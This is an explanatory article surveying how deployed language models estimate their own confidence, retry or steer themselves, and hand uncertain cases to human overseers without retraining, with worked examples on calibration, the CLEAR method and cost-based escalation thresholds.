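# How deployed language models monitor themselves and hand control to people without retraining, and who answers for the result

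## What self-monitoring, handover and accountability mean for a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. After training, the company that built the model (the provider) releases it, and other organisations (the deployers) put it to use. A hospital, for example, might use it to draft replies to patients. The weights normally don't change after release, so the model can repeat its mistakes.

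*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code that surrounds a model its harness. The harness assembles the prompt (the text that the model receives), processes the answer, runs outside tools and calls the model again if the task needs it. A hospital that cannot change the weights can usually still change the harness to add a check, a second attempt, or a step that shows the model's draft to a nurse.

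Deployers often lack access to the obvious remedy for a recurring mistake, which is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on corrected examples. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the timetable for closing the company's self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and everyone else loses it on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model. For tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI set that date at 23 October 2026.

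A deployer that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, has the access needed to retrain it, but somebody must first find the model's mistakes and label them correctly. Retraining can also damage what the model could already do. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on restaurant reviews that it had misclassified. Its score on the test reviews rose from 79.75 to 81.23 out of 100, but its score on a separate set of reviews fell from 80.03 to 76.43. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen in a frontier model, but a deployer would still have to test for the risk.

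### Monitoring and control

If a model's weights cannot change, the remaining option is to catch its errors as they happen. Psychologists have long studied how people do this with their own thinking. They call it metacognition, or "thinking about thinking", and usually trace the idea to the developmental psychologist John Flavell's work of 1979. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides the mind into an object level, which does the work, such as recalling a word, and a meta level, which holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop an action. The paper compares monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking doesn't tell the speaker what is happening at the other end, so control needs monitoring to be useful.

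Monitoring and control can exist separately. Nelson and Narens describe a spy-like mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A model that prints "40% sure" under a reply that goes to the patient regardless is in much the same position. A harness that makes the model answer every question twice, regardless of how the first attempt went, has control without monitoring.

A person can also monitor themselves and act on the result, yet still go wrong because the monitoring is inaccurate. In one of Nelson and Narens's experiments, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly on a test, but they recalled 49%. They stopped studying far too early because they overestimated how well they had learned the material. Nelson and Narens therefore treat a person's report about their own mind like a telescope, an instrument whose distortions need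 to be measured. It seems right to treat a language model's statements about itself the same way.

AI researchers use the word "metacognition" loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found that the field has no agreed definition and that many papers use the term to mean only that a model reflects on its output and revises it. It helps to separate two parts of metacognition. Self-monitoring is any process that uses a model's outputs or internal states to estimate whether it is wrong. Metacognitive control is what changes as a result, such as another attempt, a stop, or a question to a person. Neither term implies that the model is conscious.

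### How good is a confidence signal?

Self-monitoring usually produces a number, called the confidence signal, that is meant to track the chance that an answer is right. This signal can come from the model's own words ("I am 80% sure"), the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, how often its repeated answers to the same question agree, or the activity inside the network.

There are two ways to judge such a number, and they are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly, and three different signals are available for the same ten answers.

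| Answer | Right? | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | no | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | no | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 7 | yes | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 8 | no | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 9 | yes | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 90% | 40% |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 60% every time and 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this case to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Signal B is poorly calibrated but scores every right answer higher than every wrong one, so a person who checked only the answers below 95% would find all four errors without checking any right answers.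 Yet anyone who read the scores as probabilities would have 90% confidence in four wrong answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two answers.

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Signal A scores 0. Signal B has a gap of 90 points on four answers and 1 point on six, which averages to about 37 points, or 0.37. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Signal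 B scores 1 and signal A scores 0.5.

Signal C is closer to what deployers can expect. It is perfectly calibrated (four of the five answers at 80% are right, as are two of the five at 40%), and its AUROC is 17/24, about 0.71. Suppose the model passes a decision to a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold of 50%. The model then acts on five answers, one of them wrong, and the person receives five, two of which were already right. Yona and colleagues ran a larger simulation of a well-calibrated signal with the same AUROC, for a model that gets a quarter of its questions wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hands the withheld questions to a person instead, those correct answers are not lost, but the person has to review the questions.

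Measurements of real models show the same split between ranking and calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3 4B, on seven tasks. The confidence signal ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But its calibration error averaged 0.16, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about 16 percentage points. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared a range of methods and found a persistent trade-off, with no method best on both measures. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean the ranking of answers, which most other papers call discrimination, so two papers can report opposite findings about "calibration" without disagreeing.

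A deployer can also fix signal B's fault more easily than signal A's. Given some answers already marked right or wrong, they could relabel signal B's 90% as "almost certainly wrong" and its 99% as "almost certainly right". Relabelling can't fix signal A, because signal A gives every answer the same number.

### Three things "tuning-free" can mean

That relabelling changes no weights, but somebody has to produce the marked answers it needs. "Tuning-free" means only that a deployed model's behaviour will change while its weights do not. Methods that share the label differ a good deal in how much work they require beforehand.

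Some methods are prompt-only, meaning that the deployer rewrites the instructions, or a user points out an error and asks for another try. Any customer of any provider can use them, though some require human labour. When Tan and colleagues tried a prompt-only method with GPT-4 on the restaurant reviews, its score rose from 45.87 to 48.32, but a person had to spot the mistakes first.

Other methods need labelled past runs. The deployer collects earlier answers, marks each one right or wrong, and uses the record to choose a threshold or correct a scale. This involves no gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment of numbers by which models normally learn. Lamb and colleagues come close to this. They leave the weights alone and fit only the temperature, a number that controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. They fit it by gradient descent, so the method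 is arguably not tuning-free. The practical burden is that they fit it afresh for each model and each new dataset. A hospital following the same approach would need marked examples from its own wards, since a temperature fitted to trivia questions might not suit them.

The remaining methods require training in advance. One of them is CLEAR, the framework by Tan and colleagues that the phrase "tuning-free accountable intervention" comes from. They fine-tune the model on labelled text beforehand so that it can correct itself later with no further training. A deployer without access to the weights can use a method like this only if the provider has already done that training.

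### Where control can go

When the confidence signal is low, the response that takes the fewest resources is to have the same model do more computation on the question. CLEAR does this by switching on more of the model's internal modules, and a harness can do it by asking for several answers and comparing them. The model can also look something up. Yona and colleagues argue that access to search makes it even more important for a model to have a good sense of its own uncertainty, because that should determine when it searches and how much it relies on the results. In each case, the new answer comes from the same weights as the doubtful one.

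Control can pass instead to a stronger model, which engineers call routing. This saves money because a cheap model handles the easy questions and an expensive model is used only for the hard ones. Ideally the system would route a question before the cheap model works on it, but the model's confidence can be much less informative at that point. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models gave before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 before, which is no better than chance, and 0.79 after. The gain was smaller for questions of factual recall.

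Control can also pass to a person, which is called handover here and escalation or deferral in many papers. The person who receives the case is the overseer, and an overseer who replaces or reverses what the model did has overridden it. In a clinical example from Liu and colleagues, when the evidence conflicts or key facts about the patient are missing, the system should report that it does not know and direct the case to a clinician. Handover costs more than a rerun and takes longer, but it brings in somebody who has information the model may lack, such as what a clinician can learn from the patient in the next room, and whom others can hold to account.

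### Two senses of accountability

"Accountable" in the title of the CLEAR paper means that people can trace a decision afterwards. Tan and colleagues trace a predicted label back through the model's intermediate judgements to the words of the input. For one film review, the trace shows that the model's judgement of the cinematography changed from negative to positive once extra modules were used, and how much that judgement contributed to the overall rating.

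Lawyers and regulators usually use "accountability" differently, to mean the duty of a person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is the part of that duty that a court can enforce. The duty may fall on the provider, the deployer or the overseer. A trace may help to settle which of them is at fault, but only a person or organisation can apologise to a patient or pay damages. Conversely, a nurse who signs off a model's reply may have to answer for it without being able to find out how the model produced it.

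There are four main views on what should happen when a model's confidence is low. The first is that the model should find and correct its own errors, with no person involved. The second is that the system should hand doubtful cases to people, using confidence signals that existing models already supply. The third is that those signals are too weak, and developers should train models to hand cases over. The fourth, which starts from the law, is that a human must have the power to override the system however confident it is.

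## The case for models that find and correct their own errors

If a model could find and fix its own mistakes, nobody would have to read through its work to catch them. If a hospital adopts a model because its nurses have no time to write replies, they won't have time to check every reply either. Tan and colleagues built CLEAR on this argument. They object that prompting and fine-tuning both need a person to find the errors first, and that fine-tuning also risks catastrophic forgetting.

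Their alternative borrows from human psychology. People handle a hard case with the brain they already have, by noticing that it is hard and concentrating. Tan and colleagues want a model to do something similar, detecting its own doubtful predictions and putting more computation into them. This is attractive even if the gains are small, because extra computation costs much less than an expert's time, and experts don't have to find the errors that the model corrects.

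### How CLEAR works

CLEAR classifies text. For example, it might predict a diner's star rating of a restaurant from the written review. Tan and colleagues make two changes to a small existing language model before training it on the task.

CLEAR first changes how the model reaches its answer. An ordinary classifier converts the text into a long list of numbers and computes the label directly from that list. CLEAR instead uses the list to score a few named concepts. For restaurant reviews, these are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. It then multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the label. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because information about the review can affect the label only through the concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed it for images in 2020.

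Training has to teach the concepts as well as the label, so somebody has to label every training text for each concept and for its star rating. CLEAR minimises the sum L(label) + γ · L(concepts), where each L measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers, and γ sets how much the concepts count. Tan and colleagues got their best results with γ at 10.

The second change is inside the model. A language model is a stack of layers, and roughly two-thirds of its weights sit in one kind of component, the multilayer perceptron. CLEAR divides or copies these components into several parallel modules, which engineers call experts, and adds routers, small networks that choose which experts will process a given text. Mixture-of-experts models already used this arrangement to save computation, since only a few experts run at a time. CLEAR gives each concept its own router, so that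 the judgement about food can run through different experts from the judgement about noise. The router scores the experts, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and keeps the T experts with the largest shares. The layer's output is then

x′ = Σₖ Σₘ rₖ(x)ₘ · eₘ(x)

where x is the layer's input, eₘ(x) is the output of expert m, and rₖ(x)ₘ is the share that the router for concept k gave that expert (zero for the experts it left out).

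Those shares also serve as a confidence signal. A router that gives nearly everything to one expert has made a clear choice, and one that spreads its shares evenly hasn't. Entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of option j. For a router with four experts, shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.59 (using natural logarithms). Four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, which is the maximum. CLEAR computes entropy in two places, on the routers' shares in the last expert layer and on the concept scores. Tan and colleagues plotted the concept scores and found that wrong predictions did tend to have higher entropy.

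The next step is to decide how much entropy is too much. CLEAR leaves this to K-means clustering, a standard procedure that sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups by assigning each one to the nearest group average and then recalculating the averages until nothing moves. With two groups, one holds the confident cases and the other the doubtful ones, and nobody has to pick a threshold. CLEAR flags a concept judgement if both signals put it on the doubtful side. (The paper's own sentence on this has the *confidence* exceeding the threshold, which would flag the surest judgements. The method only makes sense if that means entropy.)

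When a judgement is flagged, the router activates more experts (T′ instead of T) and the model judges the concept again, with no change to its weights. Tan and colleagues found that adding experts this way barely helped after ordinary training, so they gradually raise the number of active experts from T to T′ during training, starting about halfway through.

The concept bottleneck also lets people trace a prediction back to its concepts. A concept's influence on the label is its activation times its weight, I(cₖ) = âₖ · wₖ. In one example, a reviewer mentioned that a bar in Phoenix played hip hop. The model first scored noise as positive and predicted five stars. With more experts, it changed noise to unknown and correctly predicted four. Anyone checking the prediction can see that noise was the concept that changed and calculate exactly how much it contributed. The trace also shows which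 experts contributed to the judgement about noise, but not what they computed, so it can't explain why the model first treated the hip hop as a positive.

### What the tests found

Tan and colleagues tested CLEAR on three sets of texts. CEBaB has 1,685 test reviews of restaurants, labeled from one to five stars. IMDB-C has film reviews labeled positive or negative. ASAP-C has 283 test essays by students, which the model grades from 0 to 9. Two master's students marked concepts such as reasoning and language in the essays by hand. The starting models were the base-size version of T5 and a version of OPT with 350 million weights, both far smaller than current commercial models.

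The scores are macro F1, where 100 is perfect. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it assigns the label with how many of the texts that should get the label it finds. Macro F1 is the average over all labels, each counted equally. For the essays, the label score is instead the error in the grade, so lower is better.

The extra experts improved both models on all three datasets, though the gains were small. Concept scores rose by between 1.6 and 3.0 points and label scores by between 0.3 and 0.9. With T5 on CEBaB, for example, the concept score rose from 89.63 to 91.25 and the label score from 81.30 to 82.14. The T5 model's grading error on the essays fell from 0.694 to 0.624.

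Some of the gains are too small to mean much individually. IMDB-C has only 50 test reviews, so one review is worth about two points. The label score with T5 rose by 0.32, averaged over three runs, which is less than a single review would normally change the score in one run. On CEBaB, CLEAR's final label score is 82.14 in the main results table but 81.80 in the table for the ablation (an experiment that swaps out parts of a method to see what each contributes), so the gain is either 0.84 or 0.50 points.

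In one version of the ablation, the paper's most informative experiment, Tan and colleagues used the true labels to flag exactly the predictions that were wrong, as a perfect error detector would. The label score rose 0.76 points, from 81.30 to 82.06. (That is below 82.14, so 81.80 is probably the better figure for ordinary CLEAR.) Even perfect self-monitoring would have closed only about 4% of the gap between 81.30 and a perfect score, which limits what better detection could add. *More Yap Less Meaning*, a 2026 study of self-improvement in small models, relies on the same logic: if a model fails to improve with access to the right answers, it will fail without them.

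In another version, the model used all its experts on every review, and its label score fell by 2.49 points, which Tan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. So it matters which cases get the extra computation, and CLEAR's choice of cases captured about two-thirds of the benefit of a perfect choice. Most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even with more experts.

CLEAR also has simpler alternatives. The table below gives label scores for methods built on T5. Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed shift to some of its internal activations on every input. Concept embedding models are a more elaborate kind of concept bottleneck, and a person has to identify their errors.

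| Method | CEBaB (higher is better) | IMDB-C (higher is better) | ASAP-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5, no correction | 82.65 | 79.87 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned T5, tuned again on its errors | 83.34 | 81.53 | 0.581 |
| T5 with inference-time intervention | 83.29 | 81.25 | 0.634 |
| Concept embedding model, after correction | 81.42 | 80.72 | 0.684 |
| CLEAR, before correction | 81.30 | 80.63 | 0.694 |
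| CLEAR, after correction | 82.14 | 80.95 | 0.624 |

The 2024 version of the paper reports that CLEAR beats every baseline both before and after correction, but this table contradicts that. On CEBaB, an ordinary fine-tuned T5 that never corrects itself scores higher than CLEAR after correction. Inference-time intervention beats CLEAR on two of the three datasets, and tuning the model again on its errors beats it on all three. However, tuning again lowered T5's score on the separate development reviews for CEBaB from 82.64 to 80.67, while inference-time intervention caused no such drop.

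CLEAR is the best of the concept bottleneck models. People can trace its labels, unlike those of the plain methods, but it is about a point less accurate than those methods on CEBaB. That loss may be acceptable to somebody who has to justify decisions, provided that the concepts in the trace are right. On IMDB-C, CLEAR's concept score was only 71.67 after correction, well below its label score of 80.95. A reader who traced those labels would often find a correct verdict on a film based on a misreading of the acting or the storyline.

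### What CLEAR needs first, and what gets past it

CLEAR saves human effort after deployment partly because people choose the concepts and label the texts beforehand. A large language model can supply the concept labels instead, but this is risky. When Tan and colleagues trained one kind of concept bottleneck model on noisy GPT-4 labels as a baseline, correction made its predictions worse. With T5, its score on CEBaB fell from 77.22 to 76.87, and its error on the essays rose from 0.891 to 0.936.

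The concepts also limit where CLEAR can work. Four concepts cover most of what matters in a restaurant review, but patients can write to a hospital about anything, which is too varied for such a short list. Tan and colleagues did not try the method on large mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral because training them on these datasets was impractical.

One weakness of k-means as an error detector is that, when set to find two groups, it returns two even if the model has made no mistakes or only mistakes. CLEAR's requirement that both signals agree makes the flagged group smaller but doesn't ensure that its size matches the number of errors. K-means also needs a collection of cases to sort, so a deployer that handles one message at a time would have to keep a record of earlier messages and assume that new ones resemble them.

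The detector misses errors that the model makes with confidence. Suppose the training reviews used "sick" only as a complaint, and a diner writes "the ribs were sick" as praise. The model may score the food as negative with very low entropy, so it won't switch on the extra experts.

Finally, CLEAR never refers a case to a person. If the second judgement is as uncertain as the first, the model still issues a label, and the user has no reason to treat that label differently from any other. Tan and colleagues count this independence from people as an advantage, and it probably is one for sorting film reviews. But in the medical cases they use to motivate their work, the model would issue a doubtful diagnosis after one automatic retry.

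### Does a second look help?

Most researchers who study self-correction ask the model to review its own answer, without adding special modules. They call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside help, such as a search engine or a person's feedback. It needs no preparation, and any deployer can try it.

If a model knows the right answer, why didn't it give that answer the first time? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised this question in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that models were usually less accurate after reviewing their answers. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems correctly at first, 91.5% after one round of review, and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, partly because the wrong options were plausible enough to make it abandon its first choice.

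Huang and colleagues explained why earlier papers had reported improvements. Some experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same help, its score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Other experiments had unfairly compared a debate among several copies of a model with a single attempt, although the debate used more responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and a simple majority vote 88.2%.

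These were models from 2023, but doubts about self-correction continued. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown successful self-correction from a model's own prompted feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. More recent results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found substantial gains both with and without outside help, though the gains with outside sources were more consistent.

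Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and got clearer results by looking at each type of task separately. The models did best on satisfiability problems, which require assigning true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Checking a solution to these problems is much easier than finding one. Having the models review their answers removed about 66% of the errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.63% to 92.74%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

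On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, the models spoiled about two right answers for every three wrong ones they fixed. DeepSeek V3.1 fixed 14.1% of the answers on one open-ended set and spoiled only 2.4%, but on other sets some models gained little or got worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of the answers on one multiple-choice set and spoiled 13.25%. Since only 35% of its first answers were right, it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 10.56% on expert-level questions and spoiled 9.32%. Across the types of question in one benchmark, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to verify. This explains much of the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' paper. A model can improve on its first answer if checking is easier than solving, but checking isn't easier for many of the questions that deployers care about, such as whether a symptom is serious.

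Another possible answer is that models can spot errors but don't look for them in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The blind spot is the percentage by which the success rate falls when the error is in the model's own reply. A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

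The cause seems to lie in training. The example conversations that developers use to train these models almost never show someone making a mistake and then fixing it. Reasoning models, whose training data is full of such examples, had little or no blind spot. Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

The planted errors make the effect look larger than it would be in use. A deployer would face mistakes that models make naturally, and when Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as somebody else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* recommends having the model review its work in a separate session, so that the work no longer appears as its own, but on Tsui's figures this would catch only a small share of the errors.

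### Intervening only when an error seems likely

The word "Wait" had a very different effect in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Sun and colleagues gave 1,319 school maths problems to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and inserted "Wait, let me double check" just before each final answer. Accuracy fell by 30.5 points. Tsui had added the word only after errors, so it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues added it to every solution, and most of the model's answers had been right.

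They then tried to apply the same interventions only where needed. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict, just before the final answer, whether that answer would be wrong. It ranked solutions well, with a peak AUROC of 0.87. Intervening only on the 12.3% of problems the classifier flagged reduced the loss caused by "Wait" to 0.7 points. The mildest intervention, which prompted the model to write one more step, went from a loss of 1.59 points to a gain of 0.91.

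The classifier flagged about 162 problems, 90 of which the model was getting wrong. The extra step fixed 26 of those but spoiled 14 answers that had been right, so the net gain was only 12 correct answers out of 1,319. The classifier also depended heavily on the setting in which Sun and colleagues had trained it. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on harder maths, 0.64 on general exam questions, and 0.60 on the same school problems when the model could lay out its work freely instead of in numbered steps. A deployer would have to collect labelled runs for each new kind of task.

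Another method, activation steering, changes the model's activations directly instead of its text. *GAPS* (2026) describes it as adding a direction to the model's hidden state while it runs, with no training of the weights and little extra computation. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing the model's activations on contrasting examples, such as right and wrong answers, as in inference-time intervention. Tan and colleagues objected that intervening on every example slows the model down, but the more serious problem is that a constant push also moves cases that were fine. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) found that, with a common way of choosing the direction, correct reasoning received a push of strength 0.394 when faulty reasoning received a push of strength 1.

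Conditional steering tries to avoid this by acting only when something suggests an error. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) does so when part of the model's activation drifts towards a region that the researchers associate with mistakes. Another method, MERA, looks for the smallest push that would satisfy a detector. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets it out, MERA solves

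minimise ‖v‖² subject to p̂(h + v) ≤ α

where h is the model's activation, v is the push, p̂ is the detector's estimate of the problem and α is the most that the designer will tolerate. If the estimate is already below α, the smallest sufficient push is zero and the method leaves the case alone. A confident error that the detector misses gets no push either.

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, reported some of the largest gains. They looked for neurons whose average activation was positive when the model reasoned correctly and negative when it didn't, or the reverse, and adjusted about 50 of them whenever a classifier predicted failure from the question alone. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 47.83% to 60.87% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and from 40.91% to 54.55% on the 2025 problems. Judging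 by these percentages, the test sets had just 23 and 22 problems, so each gain amounts to three more correct answers. Without the classifier to limit the adjustment, the model got one fewer right on the first set and two fewer on the second. On larger and easier sets, where chance affects the results less, the method added 0.76 percentage points on school maths and 1.60 on a mixed set of 500 problems.

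Detecting an error inside a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it there. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied models that got the sign of an answer wrong, confusing plus and minus. Several layers contributed to the sign, so if an intervention missed some of them, the others compensated. The paper also found no direction that separated a correct minus from a wrong one. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) studied models that choose actions, such as which tool to call, and found that steering a model away from one invalid action can lead it to choose another. The same correction can also damage choices that were right, so counting only the errors that disappear would overstate its benefit.

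A more modest aim is to steer the model towards admitting that it doesn't know. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this on three open models with 4,000 factual questions. Steering only when a detector triggered it made the models abstain on more of their uncertain errors than constant steering did, with the same harm to other answers. In one model, the abstention rate on those errors rose by 25 points with the detector and 12 without it, but in the other two the detector's advantage was only 2 to 4 points. The detector flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 points, so confident errors remained the hardest to catch.

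Some errors come from the question itself, and no amount of extra reasoning or steering will fix them. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, steered a small reasoning model on every question and raised its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions from 56.8% to 59.7%. They also reviewed the 63 questions in that set that a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, got wrong. Twelve were ambiguous, and 14 had lost a figure needed to answer them. One of these described a woman with heartburn and a chronic cough, and the answer depended on a chest scan showing scarred lungs. The model answered without the scan and did not mention that anything was missing.

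## The case for handing over when the model is unsure, without retraining

Finding an error is often easier than fixing it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on school maths, the classifier flagged about 162 solutions, of which 90 were wrong. Prompting the model to write one more step gained only 12 correct answers. If the harness had sent all the flagged solutions to someone who could do school maths, the gain would have been close to 90, and that person would have checked only one in eight of all the solutions.

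CLEAR had the same limitation. Even a perfect error detector barely raised its score, because the model still had to correct the flagged predictions itself. The same detector would have helped far more if a competent reader had corrected them instead.

A model doesn't need to fix an error if the system around it can tell which cases to pass to a person. The person who takes over may also be able to look up what the model lacks, such as a chest scan missing from an exam question about a chronic cough. Deployers don't have to wait for new training methods, because existing models already provide confidence signals, some of which require asking the model only one more question.

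### A threshold from two costs

A system that handed over every case would save nobody any work, so it needs a rule for choosing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from two costs. If the model acts and is wrong, somebody pays the cost of the error, E. If it hands over, somebody pays for the overseer's time, H. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Acting then costs (1 − p) × E on average, while handing over costs H whatever p is. Handing over is cheaper when

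H < (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p < 1 − H/E

The threshold is 1 − H/E. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that every other threshold has a higher expected cost if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to settle small claims. Reviewing a claim takes $5 of staff time, and a wrongly settled claim costs $20 on average. A review is then worth its cost when the model is less than 75% likely to be right (1 − 5/20). At 70%, letting the model act costs $6 on average (30% of $20), so a $5 review saves $1. At 80%, letting it act costs $4, so a review wastes $1.

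The confidence threshold for handing over depends only on the ratio between the cost of a review and the cost of an error. If a review costs $5, the threshold is 50% for a $10 error, 95% for a $100 error and 99.5% for a $1,000 error. For the $1,000 error, the system has to distinguish an answer that is 99% likely to be right from one that is 99.9% likely, and a deployer would need thousands of marked answers to check whether the system's confidence signal can do that.

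Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims, and the model's true chance of being right is spread evenly across them from 50% to 100%. Reviewing every claim costs $5,000. Letting the model settle them all also costs $5,000, because it gets a quarter of them wrong. Under the rule, staff review the 500 claims where that chance is below 75%, which costs $2,500. The model settles the other 500, and its errors cost an average of $2.50 per claim. The total is $3,750, which is $1,250 less than either alternative.

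Now suppose the model's confidence runs 10 points too high, so that it reports 75% when its true chance is 65%. It then settles 200 claims that staff should have reviewed, and each costs a dollar more on average than a review would have. That loses $200 of the saving. If confidence runs 20 points too high, the loss is $800, because twice as many claims go the wrong way and the average loss on each one doubles too. At 25 points too high, the model settles everything and the saving is gone. Confidence that runs too low does the same damage in this example, since staff spend time on claims that the model would have settled more cheaply. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result, that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. (They also measured the thresholds that models follow when left to decide for themselves, and these vary widely from one model to the next.)

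### When the overseer is sometimes wrong

The derivation assumes that the overseer always gets the case right. Suppose instead that the insurer's staff wrongly settle 10% of the claims they review. A handover now costs $5 for the review plus $2 for the errors that survive it. Acting is cheaper whenever (1 − p) × $20 is less than $7, so the threshold drops to 65%. In general, the system should hand over when

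p < 1 − H/E − h

where h is the overseer's error rate. The claim at 70%, which was worth a review when the staff were perfect, now belongs with the model. The 10% is only an illustration, and real error rates may depend on how the system presents the case.

Staff time is also limited. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, minimises the sum of the loss from errors the system accepts, the loss remaining after human review, and the cost of review. It also limits the share of documents reviewed to what staff can handle. If the insurer's staff were never wrong but could review only 200 of the 1,000 claims, the threshold would have to fall from 75% to 60%. The model would then settle 300 claims that were worth reviewing, at an extra cost of $450.

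A cap also means staff must choose which cases to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the cases the model is most likely to get wrong aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. For example, a claim with a 10% chance of a $500 mistake deserves more of a reviewer's time than one with a 50% chance of a $10 mistake.

### Where the confidence comes from

To apply the rule, deployers need a value for p. They can estimate it in four main ways without changing the model's weights, and these differ in the access and preparation they require.

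The simplest signal of uncertainty is the model's stated confidence. The harness shows the model its own answer and asks for a number giving how likely it is to be right. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, also try asking several times and averaging the replies. Stated confidence works with any model, but the replies often bunch around a few values, which leaves few places to put a threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested several signals for splitting answers into an automated stream and a human-reviewed one. With a language model as the judge, the system could automate only 0.5% of the answers at each of three accuracy targets, and with the answering model's own scores it could automate none.

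The same paper reports much better results from a confidence score head, a small added component that outputs a score. At a threshold of 0.53, it automated 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were right. The figures held up on answers not used to choose the threshold. But a component like this must be trained on marked answers, so an existing model does not supply one by itself.

Token probabilities give a finer scale than stated numbers. A token is a word or a piece of one, and before writing each token a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The harness asks the model whether its answer is correct, then ignores the reply and looks at the probabilities behind it:

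confidence = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO a probability of 0.08, its confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. The yes-or-no question avoids a problem with the probability of the answer itself, which is a product of many numbers below 1 and so shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the model is sure of the content.

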